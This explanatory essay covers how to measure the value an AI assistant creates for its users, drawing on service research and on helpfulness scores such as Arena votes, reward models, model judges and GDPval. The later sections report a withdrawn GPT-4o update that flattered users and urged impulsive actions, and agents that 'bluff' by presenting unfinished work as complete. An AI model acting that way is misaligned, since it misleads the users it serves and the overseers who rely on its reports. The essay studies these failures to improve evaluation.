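# Measuring the value an AI assistant creates with its user

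## What does it mean to create value with a user?

An AI assistant is a computer program that responds to requests in ordinary language, for instance by drafting a letter, explaining a tax rule or writing code. It runs on a large language model, a statistical system that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues. Raters then compare several answers to the same request, and developers train the model to produce more answers like those the raters prefer. Most measures of an assistant's quality also rely on a person or another model to judge an answer.

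The value a user gets from an answer is a separate question. Scholars of marketing and management have studied similar questions for decades in a field called service research. They have focused mostly on manufactured goods and business services, but their work is also relevant to AI assistants.

Suppose the owner of a gift shop wants to borrow £30,000 to refit it. The owner tells an assistant what the shop sells and that it had sales of £240,000 last year, then asks for a loan application with a twelve-month cash forecast. The assistant produces a clear, well-organised draft. It has no information about how sales vary by season, so it spreads them evenly over the year, at £20,000 a month, which makes the repayments look affordable.

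Suppose two shop owners receive this draft. One keeps the shop's books and sees the mistake at once: half of the year's sales come in November and December, so each of the other ten months brings in only about £12,000. This owner corrects the forecast, asks the bank for smaller repayments until Christmas, and gets a loan the shop can repay. The other owner leaves the books to a bookkeeper who comes in once a quarter. The forecast reads well, so this owner sends it to the bank and gets the loan, but by August the shop has fallen behind on repayments. Both owners received the same draft, so a rater who sees only the draft has to give it the same mark in both cases.

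### Value-in-use and the value proposition

Service researchers would say that the two drafts had the same qualities but different value-in-use, the benefit a person gets from using something for their own purpose. They contrast this with value-in-exchange, what a thing is worth in a sale, usually its price. Marketing theorists already knew the distinction in the 1950s, but it became central to a school of thought after Vargo and Lusch (2004) published *Evolving to a New Dominant Logic for Marketing*. They argued that marketing had inherited from economics the view that manufacturers put value into goods and customers receive it by buying them. They proposed replacing that view with what became known as service-dominant logic.

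Vargo and Lusch hold that people fundamentally exchange service, which is the application of specialised knowledge and skill for someone's benefit. A good is one way to deliver it. A safety razor can replace a barber's service, and they noted in 2004 that software can replace direct services from accountants, attorneys, physicians and teachers. The shop owner's assistant fits this description closely, since the draft replaces an hour with an accountant.

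It does not replace all of that hour, though. A customer who buys an appliance in place of a service still has to learn to use it, maintain it and adapt it to their own situation. An accountant who knew retail would probably have asked about Christmas, but with the assistant, at least in this conversation, the owner had to bring it up.

Vargo and Lusch concluded from this that a company can only make value propositions. A value proposition is an offer of potential value, which becomes actual when somebody uses what the company offers. *Service-dominant logic* (Vargo and Lusch, 2007) explains that a company can keep working with the customer after the customer accepts the offer, but cannot create the value by itself. This corrected some readers, who had thought that the company's part ended once the customer accepted.

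The 2004 article also suggests treating a firm's financial results as a test of a hypothesis about its value proposition, which the market can show to be false. This test is weak for an AI assistant because customers tend to pay before the use that would justify the payment, or early in that use, and a customer who cannot see the error in a draft cannot hold it against the seller. The owner who did not know the accounts, for example, might well have contentedly renewed a subscription in April, four months before the forecast failed.

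### What the user brings

If value arises in use, the user's own means of using a thing matter as much as the thing itself. Vargo and Lusch borrowed a distinction between operand resources, which people act on, and operant resources, such as skills and knowledge, which produce effects on other resources. They complained that older marketing treated customers as operand resources, with firms "segmenting" them and "penetrating" the market. In service-dominant logic, the customer's knowledge is an operant resource. By 2007 they had generalised this into the premise that all social and economic actors are "resource integrators", meaning that everyone, including companies and households, gets things done by combining resources from several places.

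The owner who knew the accounts combined the draft with the sales ledger, a memory of last December and some idea of what a bank will agree to. The other owner had the draft and a bookkeeper's telephone number, but did not call. Their outcomes differed entirely because of what each could add. An evaluator who accepts the premise therefore has to record the user's knowledge and circumstances along with the assistant's answer. Averaging over users would make the draft look moderately useful, when one owner gained a good deal and the other lost.

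In 2007, Vargo and Lusch added the premise that the beneficiary always determines value, "uniquely and phenomenologically". "Phenomenologically" here means roughly "as that person experiences it, in that person's circumstances". So no outside rater has the final say on what the loan draft was worth. But the premise doesn't specify when the beneficiary should judge. The owner who did not know the accounts would have called the draft excellent in March and something else in August, and both judgments would be the beneficiary's. An evaluator still has to decide when to ask, and whether a satisfied user who has not yet seen the consequences can judge the value.

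In their 2007 article, Vargo and Lusch denied that service-dominant logic is a theory, since it lacks law-like generalisations and the power to explain and predict, and called it a lens. They also insisted that "the customer is always a co-creator of value" is a statement of fact about all value creation, not advice to companies. The statement is true of both shop owners and would still be true if the assistant were worse, so premises of this kind cannot supply a measure of value. An evaluator can use them to decide where to look for value, though the schools of service research disagree about where that is.

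### Conversation, use or system

Part of the disagreement comes from an early slip of wording. In 2004 Vargo and Lusch wrote that the customer is always a co-producer. They soon withdrew the word, and in *Institutions and axioms* (2015) they took some of the blame for the confusion it had caused. They now use "co-production" for the customer's part in making the offering, for example by designing or finishing it. This part is optional and can range from nothing to a great deal. Value co-creation, which they say is never optional, covers the actions of many parties, often unaware of one another, that contribute to each other's wellbeing.

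In the loan case, the owner co-produces the draft by supplying the sales figure and correcting the forecast. The bookkeeper whose ledger made the correction possible did not work on the draft, but on this definition helped create the value, as did the loan officer. The distinction matters to anyone who works from conversation records, because the number of messages a user sends or edits a user makes measures co-production rather than the value created. An owner who spent a whole evening polishing the opening paragraph with the assistant but never corrected the forecast would have co-produced a great deal, and the shop would still be short of money in August.

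Grönroos and Voima, who call their approach "service logic", define co-creation much more narrowly. They divide value creation into three spheres. In the provider's sphere, a company prepares resources that have potential value. For an assistant, this would include training the model and designing the screen on which the draft appears. In the customer's sphere, the customer creates value-in-use, and the provider takes part indirectly at most, through what it has supplied. Provider and customer can create value together only in the joint sphere, where they interact directly. In the other two spheres, the provider only "facilitates" the customer's value creation.

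*On Value and Value Creation in Service* (2017) restates this model for managers. It recognises value-in-use as the only kind of value, which the customer both creates and judges. When the firm and the customer interact directly, their processes can merge into a single dialogue, and the firm may then co-create value. A conversation gives the provider an opportunity to do so, but the provider can waste it.

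An evaluator who followed this model would begin with the conversation, checking whether the assistant asked which months the money comes in and whether it marked the even spread of sales as an assumption, so that an owner who knew better could object. At those points the provider, through its assistant, could still have changed what happened. The evaluator would then separately follow the application to the bank and through the year, because at that stage the owner creates value, or fails to, without the provider.

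Vargo and Lusch reject this division between co-creating and facilitating value, calling it "essentially incomprehensible" and saying that they know of no practical use for it. They argue that interaction means mutual influence and does not require the parties to meet, since a manufactured good can carry the influence from one to another. If their earlier articles misstated the extent of co-creation, they say, the articles understated it, because value arises among many parties and not only between a firm and its customer. They therefore reworded the premise as "Value is cocreated by multiple actors, always including the beneficiary".

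The reply is persuasive about the word "interaction" but less persuasive about practical use. The line between the spheres is useful for evaluating an assistant. A question about Christmas during the conversation would have saved the loan, but by August the company behind the assistant could do nothing and would not normally know that anything was wrong. Anyone improving the assistant needs to know which failures fall on which side of that line. The line is less helpful when a cause sits in the provider's sphere but its effects appear in the customer's. If the developers trained the model on ratings from people who liked confident forecasts, the company is responsible for the confidence of this one, even though the consequences came months after the chat ended.

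The broader account does draw attention to institutions, which neither the conversation nor the owner's later use would reveal. Vargo and Lusch say that value is created in a service ecosystem, a largely self-contained and self-adjusting system of parties who combine resources, provide service to one another and share certain institutions. They use "institutions" to mean the rules, norms and habits of thought that let people cooperate without working everything out afresh. Examples include a bank's lending rules and a loan officer's habit of taking a tidy forecast as the mark of a competent borrower.

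If most applicants in a town start using assistants, every forecast becomes tidy, the loan officer can no longer judge applicants by tidiness, and the bank asks for audited accounts instead. Early users gained a benefit from their polished drafts that later users will not, and an applicant without an accountant may be worse off than before assistants existed. An evaluation that compared one owner with another in the first month would have recorded a benefit and missed these later effects. Vargo and Lusch add that value differs for each party and needs separate assessment, which here means assessing it for at least the owner, the bank, and applicants who never used the assistant.

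Heinonen, Strandvik and colleagues (2010), in *A customer‐dominant logic of service*, argue that service-dominant logic is as provider-dominant as the goods-centred thinking it replaced, because it still starts with what a company offers and asks how the customer joins in. They would start with the customer's life and ask what place, if any, the company has in it. They say this approach raises challenges for companies, including the visibility of value creation and the limits of a company's involvement and control.

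This change of starting point matters considerably in the shop owner's case. The owner is trying to keep a business going, perhaps to support a family or to sell up in five years, and the loan application takes up one evening of that effort. The owner might do better to put off the refit and not borrow at all, but a record of the conversation would show only a request for a loan application and a good answer to it. An evaluator taking this approach would spend time with the owner before and after the conversation to find out what the owner was trying to achieve, what else was available (a cousin who works in a bank, say) and what became of the shop. This work is slow and expensive, and its results are hard to compare between owners, but it is the only one of the three approaches that could reveal that the request itself was a mistake.

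### Is the assistant a resource, an actor or a channel?

In the older texts' terms, the assistant is clearly a resource, like a calculator, and the user's relationship is with the company. Vargo and Lusch wrote in 2004 that a good is an appliance for delivering service. They allowed that it may be useful in a relationship, but wrote that "inanimate items of exchange cannot have relationships". The 2015 article replaces the fixed roles of producer and consumer with general "actors", but these are still enterprises, from single persons to large firms, that benefit themselves by benefiting others. A company that sells subscriptions easily fits that description, but its assistant doesn't fit well because it is hard to say what the assistant gained from the shop owner.

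Service logic adds the possibility that the company running the assistant can co-create value with the owner through it. This depends on whether a conversation with the assistant counts as direct interaction with the company. If it doesn't, the assistant resembles a spreadsheet, and the owner creates value alone with a tool the company has supplied. In a passage that Vargo and Lusch quote against them, Grönroos and Voima allow the contact central to interaction to be "physical, virtual, or mental", which seems to include chat. Yet no employee of the company reads the owner's messages or decides on the replies. Vargo and Lusch had already noted that it is unclear what counts as an encounter between a firm and a customer in a digital world, and assistants have made the question considerably harder.

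In 2026 Vargo and new co-authors took service-dominant logic in a different direction and counted technologies among the actors. They argue that intelligence is an emergent property of the service ecosystem, whereas marketing scholarship treats artificial intelligence as a property of computing machinery. They reason that definitions of both human and machine intelligence keep returning to adaptation, which cannot be described without the environment to which something adapts. Drawing on philosophers and sociologists for whom relations come before the things they relate, they also hold that people and technologies acquire their capacities within their relations, rather than having them fully formed before they interact. On this view, intelligence is the capacity of the whole ecosystem to adjust itself through feedback, learning and changes in its institutions, and adaptation is the adjustments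 themselves. They grant that processors and algorithms are necessary, but say these become intelligent only by taking part in the wider network.

Applied to the loan, this means that the assistant has no forecasting skill of its own. There is only what the assistant, this owner, this ledger and this bank can do together. That is a plausible description of the two outcomes, but the argument for it has a gap. A capacity that shows itself only in an environment doesn't necessarily belong to that environment. A swimmer needs water, for example, but coaches still time swimmers to measure their ability. The conclusion follows only if one already accepts that relations come first, a view the paper adopts from other fields more than it argues for.

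If they are right, an evaluator can't divide the result into the user's contribution and the assistant's, because that would suppose two sets of abilities that existed before the conversation, which they deny. The evaluator can still compare users who have an assistant with users who don't. For example, a study could give some shop owners an assistant, withhold it from others, and see which group is doing better at the end of the year, without determining who contributed what. But this comparison becomes unreliable if both groups deal with the same bank and the bank changes its habits in response to one of them. The evaluator would then have to compare towns or banks instead of owners, which takes many more participants and a longer study.

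Anyone measuring value must also choose how much of an ecosystem to study. Ecosystems sit inside larger ecosystems, and a system can do well at one level while doing badly at another, as when a bank prospers from loans that ruin its borrowers. The co-authors accept that every study can cover only a part, and that the choice of part affects the findings. They recommend long-term studies, ethnography and computer simulations of many interacting parties, and they offer research propositions that they say are not hypotheses. The only ready-made indicator they mention is the growth of world GDP, as a sign of how well whole societies adapt. But GDP adds up market prices, so using it brings back value-in-exchange, the quantity that service-dominant logic had set out to displace. It would also count the interest on the bank's ruinous loans as output.

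The older answer works better for evaluation. It makes sense to treat the assistant as a resource and the company as the party responsible for it, because the benefit being measured is the user's and the company can change its product in response to a result. The older answer does need one amendment, because an assistant responds to what people tell it. Unlike a spreadsheet, it can ask about Christmas, so evaluators should also observe the conversation, even if nobody regards the assistant as a partner in it.

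### Value co-destruction

If value is always co-created, it is not obvious what to call the case of the owner who fell behind by August. In *Not always co‐creation*, Plé and Chumpitaz Cáceres (2010) argued that interactions between service systems can also have adverse consequences, and they called the adverse case value co-destruction. A service system is any arrangement of people, technology and other resources that creates value with others, and it can be a single person. *Antecedents to value diminution* quotes their definition of co-destruction as a process of interaction that ends in "a decline in at least one of the systems' well-being".

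The words "at least one" mean that the case counts even if the bank earns its fees and the assistant's provider earns its subscription while the shop loses money. Nobody has to intend the harm, either. *Antecedents to value diminution* examines agencies and their client firms, and traces lost value to resources that the two sides lacked or misused, separately and jointly. Its model has five underlying causes: absence of trust, inadequate communication, an imbalance of power or dependence, inadequate coordination, and inadequate human capital. These come from dealings between businesses and may not all apply to a person using an assistant, but two fit the loan fairly well. The owner lacked the knowledge to check a forecast, which is inadequate human capital, and the seasonal pattern of sales never came up in the conversation, which is inadequate communication. Fixing either problem would have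 been enough to prevent the harm. That might involve teaching the owner or changing the assistant, but scoring only the draft would not show the need for either.

*Value co-destruction* (Alexander and Vallström, 2023) notes that the literature presents co-destruction as the reverse of co-creation. That suggests a single scale with gains at one end and losses at the other. *Interaction value formation spaces* describes this assumption as common and limiting, because researchers pair high value with practices that fit each other and low value with practices that do not. The shop owner is a counterexample. The owner asked for a forecast, the assistant gave one, and the owner accepted it, all without friction. That smoothness led to the harm, since an awkward question would have exposed the error. A measure that treated a frictionless conversation as a sign of value would have scored this one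 near the top.

A single scale also hides mixed results. The same owner saved an accountant's fee and a weekend of work, but took on a loan the shop could not afford. Subtracting the harm from the benefit gives a single figure, but anyone who wanted to improve the assistant would need to see both.

Finally, the definition doesn't specify a baseline, though "decline" suggests a comparison with how things stood before. Suppose trade is poor and the shop, refitted with the borrowed money, ends the year £8,000 down, but without the loan it would have ended £12,000 down because the old premises were driving customers away. The owner's wellbeing has fallen since January, but the owner is £4,000 better off than they would have been without the loan. People who evaluate AI systems call this second kind of difference uplift, and it can be negative. Uplift is harder to establish because nobody can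 observe the year in which the owner did not borrow. But a before-and-after comparison can mislead in good years too. If sales jump at Christmas, the owner finishes ahead of January despite the loan, and the comparison hides whatever the bad forecast cost the shop.

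## What do today's helpfulness scores measure?

An output score is a score that depends only on the request and the answer, like the rater's mark for the loan draft. We can write it as s(request, answer), and value-in-use as V(answer, user, circumstances, time). In the loan case, V depends on whether the user knows the accounts, on circumstances such as the Christmas trade and the bank's terms, and on whether it is March or August. None of this can affect s unless it is in the request. If the owner had typed that half the year's sales come in November and December, a rater could have marked the draft down for forecasting even sales across the year.

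If an evaluator knew V for everyone who might send this request, the best possible output score would be the average of V over those people at a chosen date. That average would still hide differences between users. If the draft left one owner £5,000 better off by the end of the year than no draft would have, and the other £5,000 worse off, it would score zero, the same as a draft that neither owner opened. Real scores lose more than these differences, because they replace V with somebody's opinion of the answer, usually formed soon after it arrives.

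Critics of output scores often treat three separate complaints as one: that the score leaves out the user, that it is taken too early, and that the wrong person gives it. Sorting the results by type of user would address the first, following up in August the second, and asking the owner instead of a hired rater the third. But asking the owner in March would still be too early. The person with the final say on value is also not always the best judge of an answer on the day it arrives. In March, a hired accountant, who would probably ask about Christmas, might judge it better than the owner, who didn't know the accounts.

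### Votes on public leaderboards

Arena, formerly LMArena, runs the best-known public leaderboard for everyday chat. A visitor types a request, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor picks the better answer, declares a tie or rejects both. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site reveals the models' names only after the vote, and votes from people who already knew the names do not count towards the ranking.

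Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) cites work on animal dominance and sports tournaments as well as chatbots. If assistants A and B have ratings a and b, the probability that a voter prefers A is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400))

The 400 comes from the rating scale used in chess. If A leads by 100 points, the exponent is −0.25, and 10^(−0.25) is about 0.56. A therefore wins about 1/1.56, or 64%, of comparisons. A 400-point lead gives A odds of ten to one. Fitting the model means finding the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. The win probabilities depend only on the gaps between ratings.

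On 22 November 2026, the text leaderboard of Arena (2026) covered 427 models and 9,241,799 votes. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, seven more than the runner-up. By the formula, it would win 51% of comparisons with the runner-up and 55% with the model in fifteenth place, which was 34 points behind the leader. Even Granite 4.1 8B, a far smaller model with 1,305 points, should beat the leader in about one in five comparisons.

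These percentages are averages over voters with different preferences. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) analyses about 89,000 Arena votes on 52 models in 116 languages. Most of the decisive votes were cancelled out by an opposite vote on the same two models. Evenly matched models would give the same result, and Arena tends to pair models of similar rank. The differences between languages are stronger evidence that preferences vary. Grouping votes by language or language family produced much closer agreement, and much more widely spread ratings, than grouping them at random or by task. Grok 4 was among the top five overall but came last of the 52 in the Afro-Asiatic languages, a family that includes Arabic and Hebrew. At the same error tolerance, five separate rankings fitted over 96% of the votes, while the single global ranking fitted 21%.

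The published votes do not identify the voters, so nobody can break the average scores down by person. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) finds that one rating per model cannot account for Arena's votes and connects this failure to how similar the models' answers are. Differences between voters are also a possible cause, but Arena's data cannot separate their effect from that of similar answers within a single vote.

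Leaderboard votes do fairly well on the third complaint, because the person who votes also wrote the request, although nobody knows how many voters had a real use for the answer. Arena also extends the formula to account for style, which should stop a model from gaining much through length or formatting alone. The votes do badly on timing, because voters normally choose after reading an answer but before using it.

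### Reward models

Developers cannot ask a person to rate every answer an assistant produces during training, so they train a second model, known as a reward model, to predict the ratings. They adjust the reward model until the difference between its scores for two answers to the same request predicts how often raters prefer one to the other. The usual formula is Bradley–Terry again, with the natural base e in place of 10 and without the 400. The rating now belongs to a particular answer to a particular request:

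P(raters prefer A) = 1 / (1 + e^(s(request, B) − s(request, A)))

Suppose 70% of raters prefer a forecast that states its figures confidently and 30% prefer one that marks its assumptions. The fitted gap between the two forecasts' scores is the natural logarithm of 70/30, about 0.85. The gap would be the same if every rater had a 70% chance of choosing the confident version, so you can't tell from it whether raters disagree with each other or are each unsure.

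Training adds a distortion that a leaderboard does not have. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model writes responses to a prompt, the company rates them by its reward signals, and an update makes higher-rated responses more likely. If the reward model in this example were the only signal, enough training would produce the confident forecast nearly every time. All users would then receive the answer that 70% of raters preferred, including the owners who needed to see the assumptions. In practice, OpenAI combines signals for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers, and says that the choice and weighting of these signals shape how the finished model behaves.

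All three complaints apply to a reward model trained on hired raters' judgments. The rater knows the user only through the request, judges the response just from reading it, and is not the user. A developer could address the third complaint by training on users' own ratings, as OpenAI tried in 2025.

### Language models as judges

Evaluators also prompt an ordinary language model to grade answers. The judge model receives the request, one or two answers and a set of instructions, and returns a pass, a fail or a preference. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes how Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, does this for AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of simulated business projects with thousands of source files. The assistant works alone on each task and submits finished documents. Some checks are pass or fail, such as whether a document contains a required element. Others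 compare two assistants' documents for depth of analysis or professional presentation. Each panel has three judge models from different companies, and one of the three decides each verdict, which reduces favouritism towards a judge's own model family. The company then combines the results into a single rating.

The assistant is told that it cannot interact with the user during the task and should record any clarifying assumptions when it finishes. The judge applying the pass-or-fail checks sees the documents but not the source files behind them. Such a judge could check that the shop's forecast covered twelve months and added up to £240,000, but would have no ledger to compare it with. Whether the assistant lost a mark for spreading sales evenly across the year would depend largely on whether the person who wrote the checks had considered higher sales at Christmas.

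There is decent evidence that model judges can reproduce people's immediate preferences. Earlier work summarised in *Similar Models, Broken Odds* found that strong models agree with human preferences nearly as often as people agree with each other, though they favour answers in certain positions and of certain lengths. Judges' rankings of whole models match human rankings less well. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) examines a common shortcut in which the judge compares every model with a single reference model, the anchor, instead of with every other model. For the anchors it lists, the shortcut closely reproduced the ranking from the full set of comparisons, with correlations of about 0.9 or higher on Kendall's tau, which measures agreement between rankings from −1 to 1. The correlation with Arena's human ranking was only 0.43 to 0.54, so the judge and human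 voters ordered roughly 71% to 77% of model pairs the same way.

So the judge's rankings are stable, but what they measure overlaps only partly with what voters like. Even if they matched the votes perfectly, they would not measure what happened in August any better. The complaint about the judge is strongest when the judge is a model, since a model has no loan to repay, and the other two complaints apply as well. It is also becoming harder for readers to tell votes from model judges' scores. In the summer of 2026, Arena added automatic scores to its leaderboards to give new models a rating while human votes accumulate.

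### Experts grading finished work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, uses professionals as judges. OpenAI recruited people with an average of 14 years' experience in 44 occupations. Each turned a piece of their own work into a task, consisting of a request, any files it required and the finished product. Several other experts reviewed each task. For the 220 of 1,320 tasks that OpenAI published, graders from the same occupation read the request and files, then ranked two or more unlabelled products. Each comparison took over an hour on average.

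The main result is the share of comparisons in which a model's work beats or equals the human expert's. In the original tests, Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, at 47.6%. Newer models soon did better. Towards AI's *TAI #183* later reported 70.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, compared with 38.8% for GPT-5. Human graders agreed with each other 71% of the time, which suggests that even people in the same occupation often disagree about which of two documents is better. An automated grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time.

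A win rate counts every loss equally, whether the document needs another half-hour of editing or could seriously harm its reader. When other experts reviewed the products that lost for GPT-5, they most often called them acceptable but weaker than the human's. They rated about 29% as bad or catastrophic, including roughly 3% they called catastrophic for reasons such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud.

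Patwardhan and colleagues also come closer to measuring value-in-use by estimating how much time an expert would save. GPT-5 produced its documents about 90 times as fast as the experts, who took 404 minutes on average. But someone has to review each document, which took 109 minutes, and an expert who finds it inferior has to redo the task. GPT-5 won outright 39% of the time, so the expected total is the model's 4 or 5 minutes, plus 109 for review, plus 61% of 404, or about 360 minutes. That is only 1.12 times as fast as the expert working alone, and with the older GPT-4o the expert would have finished sooner alone. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated these savings rather than observing people at work. The calculation assumes that the reviewer recognises an inferior document, which the second shop owner failed to do, and it leaves out the harm from catastrophic mistakes.

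The tasks are also unusually complete. Graders judged 89% of them well specified, and Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that finding out what a task involves takes effort in real work. When they cut the requests to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the context. A loan task written for GDPval would probably have included the monthly sales ledger that the shop owner's request lacked.

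Expert grading therefore includes some circumstances in s by writing them into the request, but it still leaves out the particular user. Whether an expert is the right judge depends on the question. A retail accountant can judge well whether a forecast is sound, but not whether this owner should borrow. The grading also ends before anyone sends the forecast to a bank.

Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, a successor to the benchmark, uses OpenAI's 220 public tasks but replaces the human professionals who graded the work with a panel of model judges. It sets its scale by giving DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1,600 points. Claude Opus 5.5 led in late November 2026 with 1,866. Using model judges makes the benchmark cheaper to update as new models appear, but its main score compares models only with each other, whereas the original compared them with a working professional.

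### Approval from people using the product

Companies that run assistants can also collect reactions from users with work to do. The simplest way is to put a thumbs-up and thumbs-down button beside each answer. In an A/B test, the company gives a small number of users a new version and compares their reactions with those of users on the old one. OpenAI looks at thumbs ratings, preferences between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use.

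Arena collects a wider set of signals for agents, assistants that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser. As first published, its agent leaderboard recorded whether the user finally approved the work, whether messages of praise outnumbered complaints, and whether the user accepted the agent's attempt to fix a mistake. Two technical signals covered recovery from failed commands and calls to nonexistent tools. Arena announced a revision of the signals in November 2026. Arena assigns models to sessions at random, so it can attribute a difference in average approval to the models rather than to their users.

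These signals address the complaint about the judge better than any other output score, because they come from the people the work was for. They also capture some of what happens between the first answer and the last. But they are still averages, and they usually stop when the session ends. Arena reports that agents occasionally present a job as complete when part of it is undone, which it calls bluffing. A user who approves the work before noticing what is missing adds a success to the agent's record. The second shop owner would have pressed thumbs up in March.

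### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. The company had relied on users' approval both in training the update and in deciding to release it. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users or agreed with them when this did not serve them. By OpenAI's account, it also validated people's doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

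The update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. As a hypothetical example, suppose the main signal subtracts 2 points for a flattering answer and the thumbs signal adds 3. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and the thumbs signal has 20%, the answer loses 1.6 points and gains 0.6, so training discourages it. With equal weights, the same scores become a loss of 1 and a gain of 1.5, so training encourages it.

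OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Its offline tests, which score answers to prepared requests, generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. None of the tests used to decide on release tracked sycophancy specifically. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called wrong. In its first public statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In the terms used here, it had measured early approval and treated it as V.

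OpenAI's account is unusually candid, but it has limits as evidence. The company called its explanation of the cause an early assessment, and did not report retraining the model without the thumbs signal to see whether the flattery went away. It also did not publish a measure of how users fared. The episode shows that users' approval conflicted with the company's own judgment of their interests, badly enough for it to withdraw a product, but not how many people were harmed or how seriously.

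This case also complicates the complaint that the wrong people judge helpfulness. The users in the A/B test were the people the model was meant to help, and they approved of it. The doubts came from employees who had spent time talking to the model and had no personal stake in its advice. More time also helped, though two days of general use were enough for OpenAI to see that the model was not behaving as intended. The company has since committed to blocking a release over such doubts even when A/B results look good.

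### Interactive evaluation, and the case for output scores

*Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* (Xuan, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation as a procedure that turns evidence into judgments, and distinguishes two kinds by the evidence they use. Response-centred evaluation judges the final answer. Interactive evaluation also uses the trajectory, which is the record of what the assistant did, what response it got and what it did next. A test is interactive only if the assistant's earlier behaviour affects what it meets later, so a fixed script of follow-up questions does not qualify, however many turns it has.

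An interactive test of the loan request would record whether the assistant asked which months the money comes in, and what it did with the answer. AA-Briefcase is interactive in a narrower sense, since the assistant can take up to 500 turns working with files that it changes as it goes, but has no user to ask. Xuan and colleagues found that many benchmarks record a trajectory but score only whether the final result succeeded. Interactive evaluation can partly bring the user back into the score, often by simulating one, but it can't measure what happens in August unless somebody keeps recording after the conversation ends.

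They want to keep response-centred evaluation. Fixed tasks let researchers compare many models under the same conditions and repeat the comparison. For work such as translation or answering factual questions, most of the relevant evidence is in the request and the answer. In the notation above, s loses little information when V hardly varies among the people who would send the same request. Checking whether twelve monthly figures add up to £240,000 is such a case, because a wrong total is bad for both owners. Xuan and colleagues would add interactive tests where the ability being tested involves interaction, without turning every evaluation into an expensive simulation.

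Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, are more critical of current practice. They argue that it steers developers towards replacing people, and they want the field to concentrate on how well people and AI perform together. Yet they too would keep standalone tests, as the first of three tiers, for quick and inexpensive screening. The second tier would use substitutes for human partners, and the third would study real participants, mainly for systems approaching release. They object that the field often treats standalone performance as the only thing worth measuring. No output score can establish whether people do better with a higher-scoring assistant.

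The time and money needed to measure outcomes are a serious argument for scoring outputs instead. For its main results, GDPval took three products from each model for each of 220 tasks and had three experts grade each product. That made 1,980 comparisons per model, each taking over an hour, before anyone had used the documents. Following a group of shop owners through a year's trading would take even longer. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026 and Claude Fable 5.2 in November. An output score can compare the two on the day the second comes out, but at that pace a year-long study of either would report on a model that Anthropic had replaced several times.

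## How has service research measured value created jointly?

Service researchers have mostly measured jointly created value by asking the people involved, which takes more work than marking a document but less than following a shop through a year's trading. Some have written questionnaires that give co-creation a score, and others have interviewed customers at length about what went well or badly. A questionnaire takes a few minutes and suits almost any product, so a company could quickly add one to its assistant. The meaning of the score would depend on how the researchers built the questionnaire and what they compared the answers with.

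### Building and checking a scale

Researchers treat co-creation as a construct, a quantity they infer from people's answers because they cannot count it directly. They measure it with a scale, which is a set of statements, called items, that people rate, for example from 1 for "strongly disagree" to 5 for "strongly agree". A scale has several items because people may react to something irrelevant in any one of them, such as an odd word, and these reactions partly cancel out in the total.

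*Value Co-Creation in the Delivery of Outcome-Based Contracts* (Ng, Nudurupati and Tasker, 2010) develops a scale using all the usual steps. It studies two contracts under which the UK Ministry of Defence paid suppliers for results instead of for repairs and spare parts. BAE Systems had to keep Tornado aircraft ready to fly for an agreed number of hours, and MBDA had to keep an air-defence missile system available to the army. Neither company could do this alone, because the ministry supplied buildings, data and staff, and its crews decided how to handle the equipment.

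To decide what the construct contains, Ng and colleagues first held 32 long interviews with staff on both sides, followed employees around the bases, and read minutes and maintenance logs. They drew out seven attributes that they believed two organisations need in order to create value together. They then adapted items from existing questionnaires on related subjects and wrote new ones to fill the gaps. Five academics and five people from industry judged whether each item matched its attribute, and the researchers removed items that most judges rejected. They sent the resulting questionnaire to 1,500 people who worked on the contracts. They received 116 replies, of which 84 were complete enough to use.

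The researchers next used exploratory factor analysis, which identifies groups of items whose answers rise and fall together. The 48 items formed seven groups, though not quite the expected ones. Items about control over one's own work fell into the same group as items about freedom to use one's judgement, so the researchers merged those two attributes. Items about expectations split into two groups, one about whether respondents understood the other side's job and one about whether the other side understood theirs. The researchers then used confirmatory factor analysis, which tests how well a stated grouping reproduces the pattern in the answers. The fit was poor with all 48 items, so they dropped 22, and the remaining 26 fitted well.

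Confirmatory analysis also gives each item a loading, written λ, which is roughly the correlation between the answers to that item and whatever its group has in common. Two standard checks use the loadings of the n items in a group:

composite reliability = (Σλ)² / [(Σλ)² + Σ(1 − λ²)]

average variance extracted = Σλ² / n

Composite reliability estimates how much of the variation in the total score for a group of items reflects the construct rather than noise, and researchers usually want at least 0.7. Average variance extracted is the share of an average item's variation that the construct accounts for, and the usual minimum is 0.5. One group in the defence scale had three items about changing the other side's conduct, with loadings of 0.733, 0.613 and 0.311. The loadings add up to 1.657, which squared is 2.75, and the leftover terms, 1 − λ² for each loading λ, add up to 1.99. Reliability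 is therefore 2.75/(2.75 + 1.99), or 0.58, and the average variance extracted is 0.34, so the group failed both checks. The researchers kept its weakest item, about influencing where the other side's staff were located, because it looked relevant.

They also checked that the groups measured different things. The usual test requires each group's average variance extracted to exceed its squared correlation with any other group. Every pair passed, but the items on cooperation and those on complementary skills passed only narrowly, with a squared correlation of 0.521 against an average variance extracted of 0.523.

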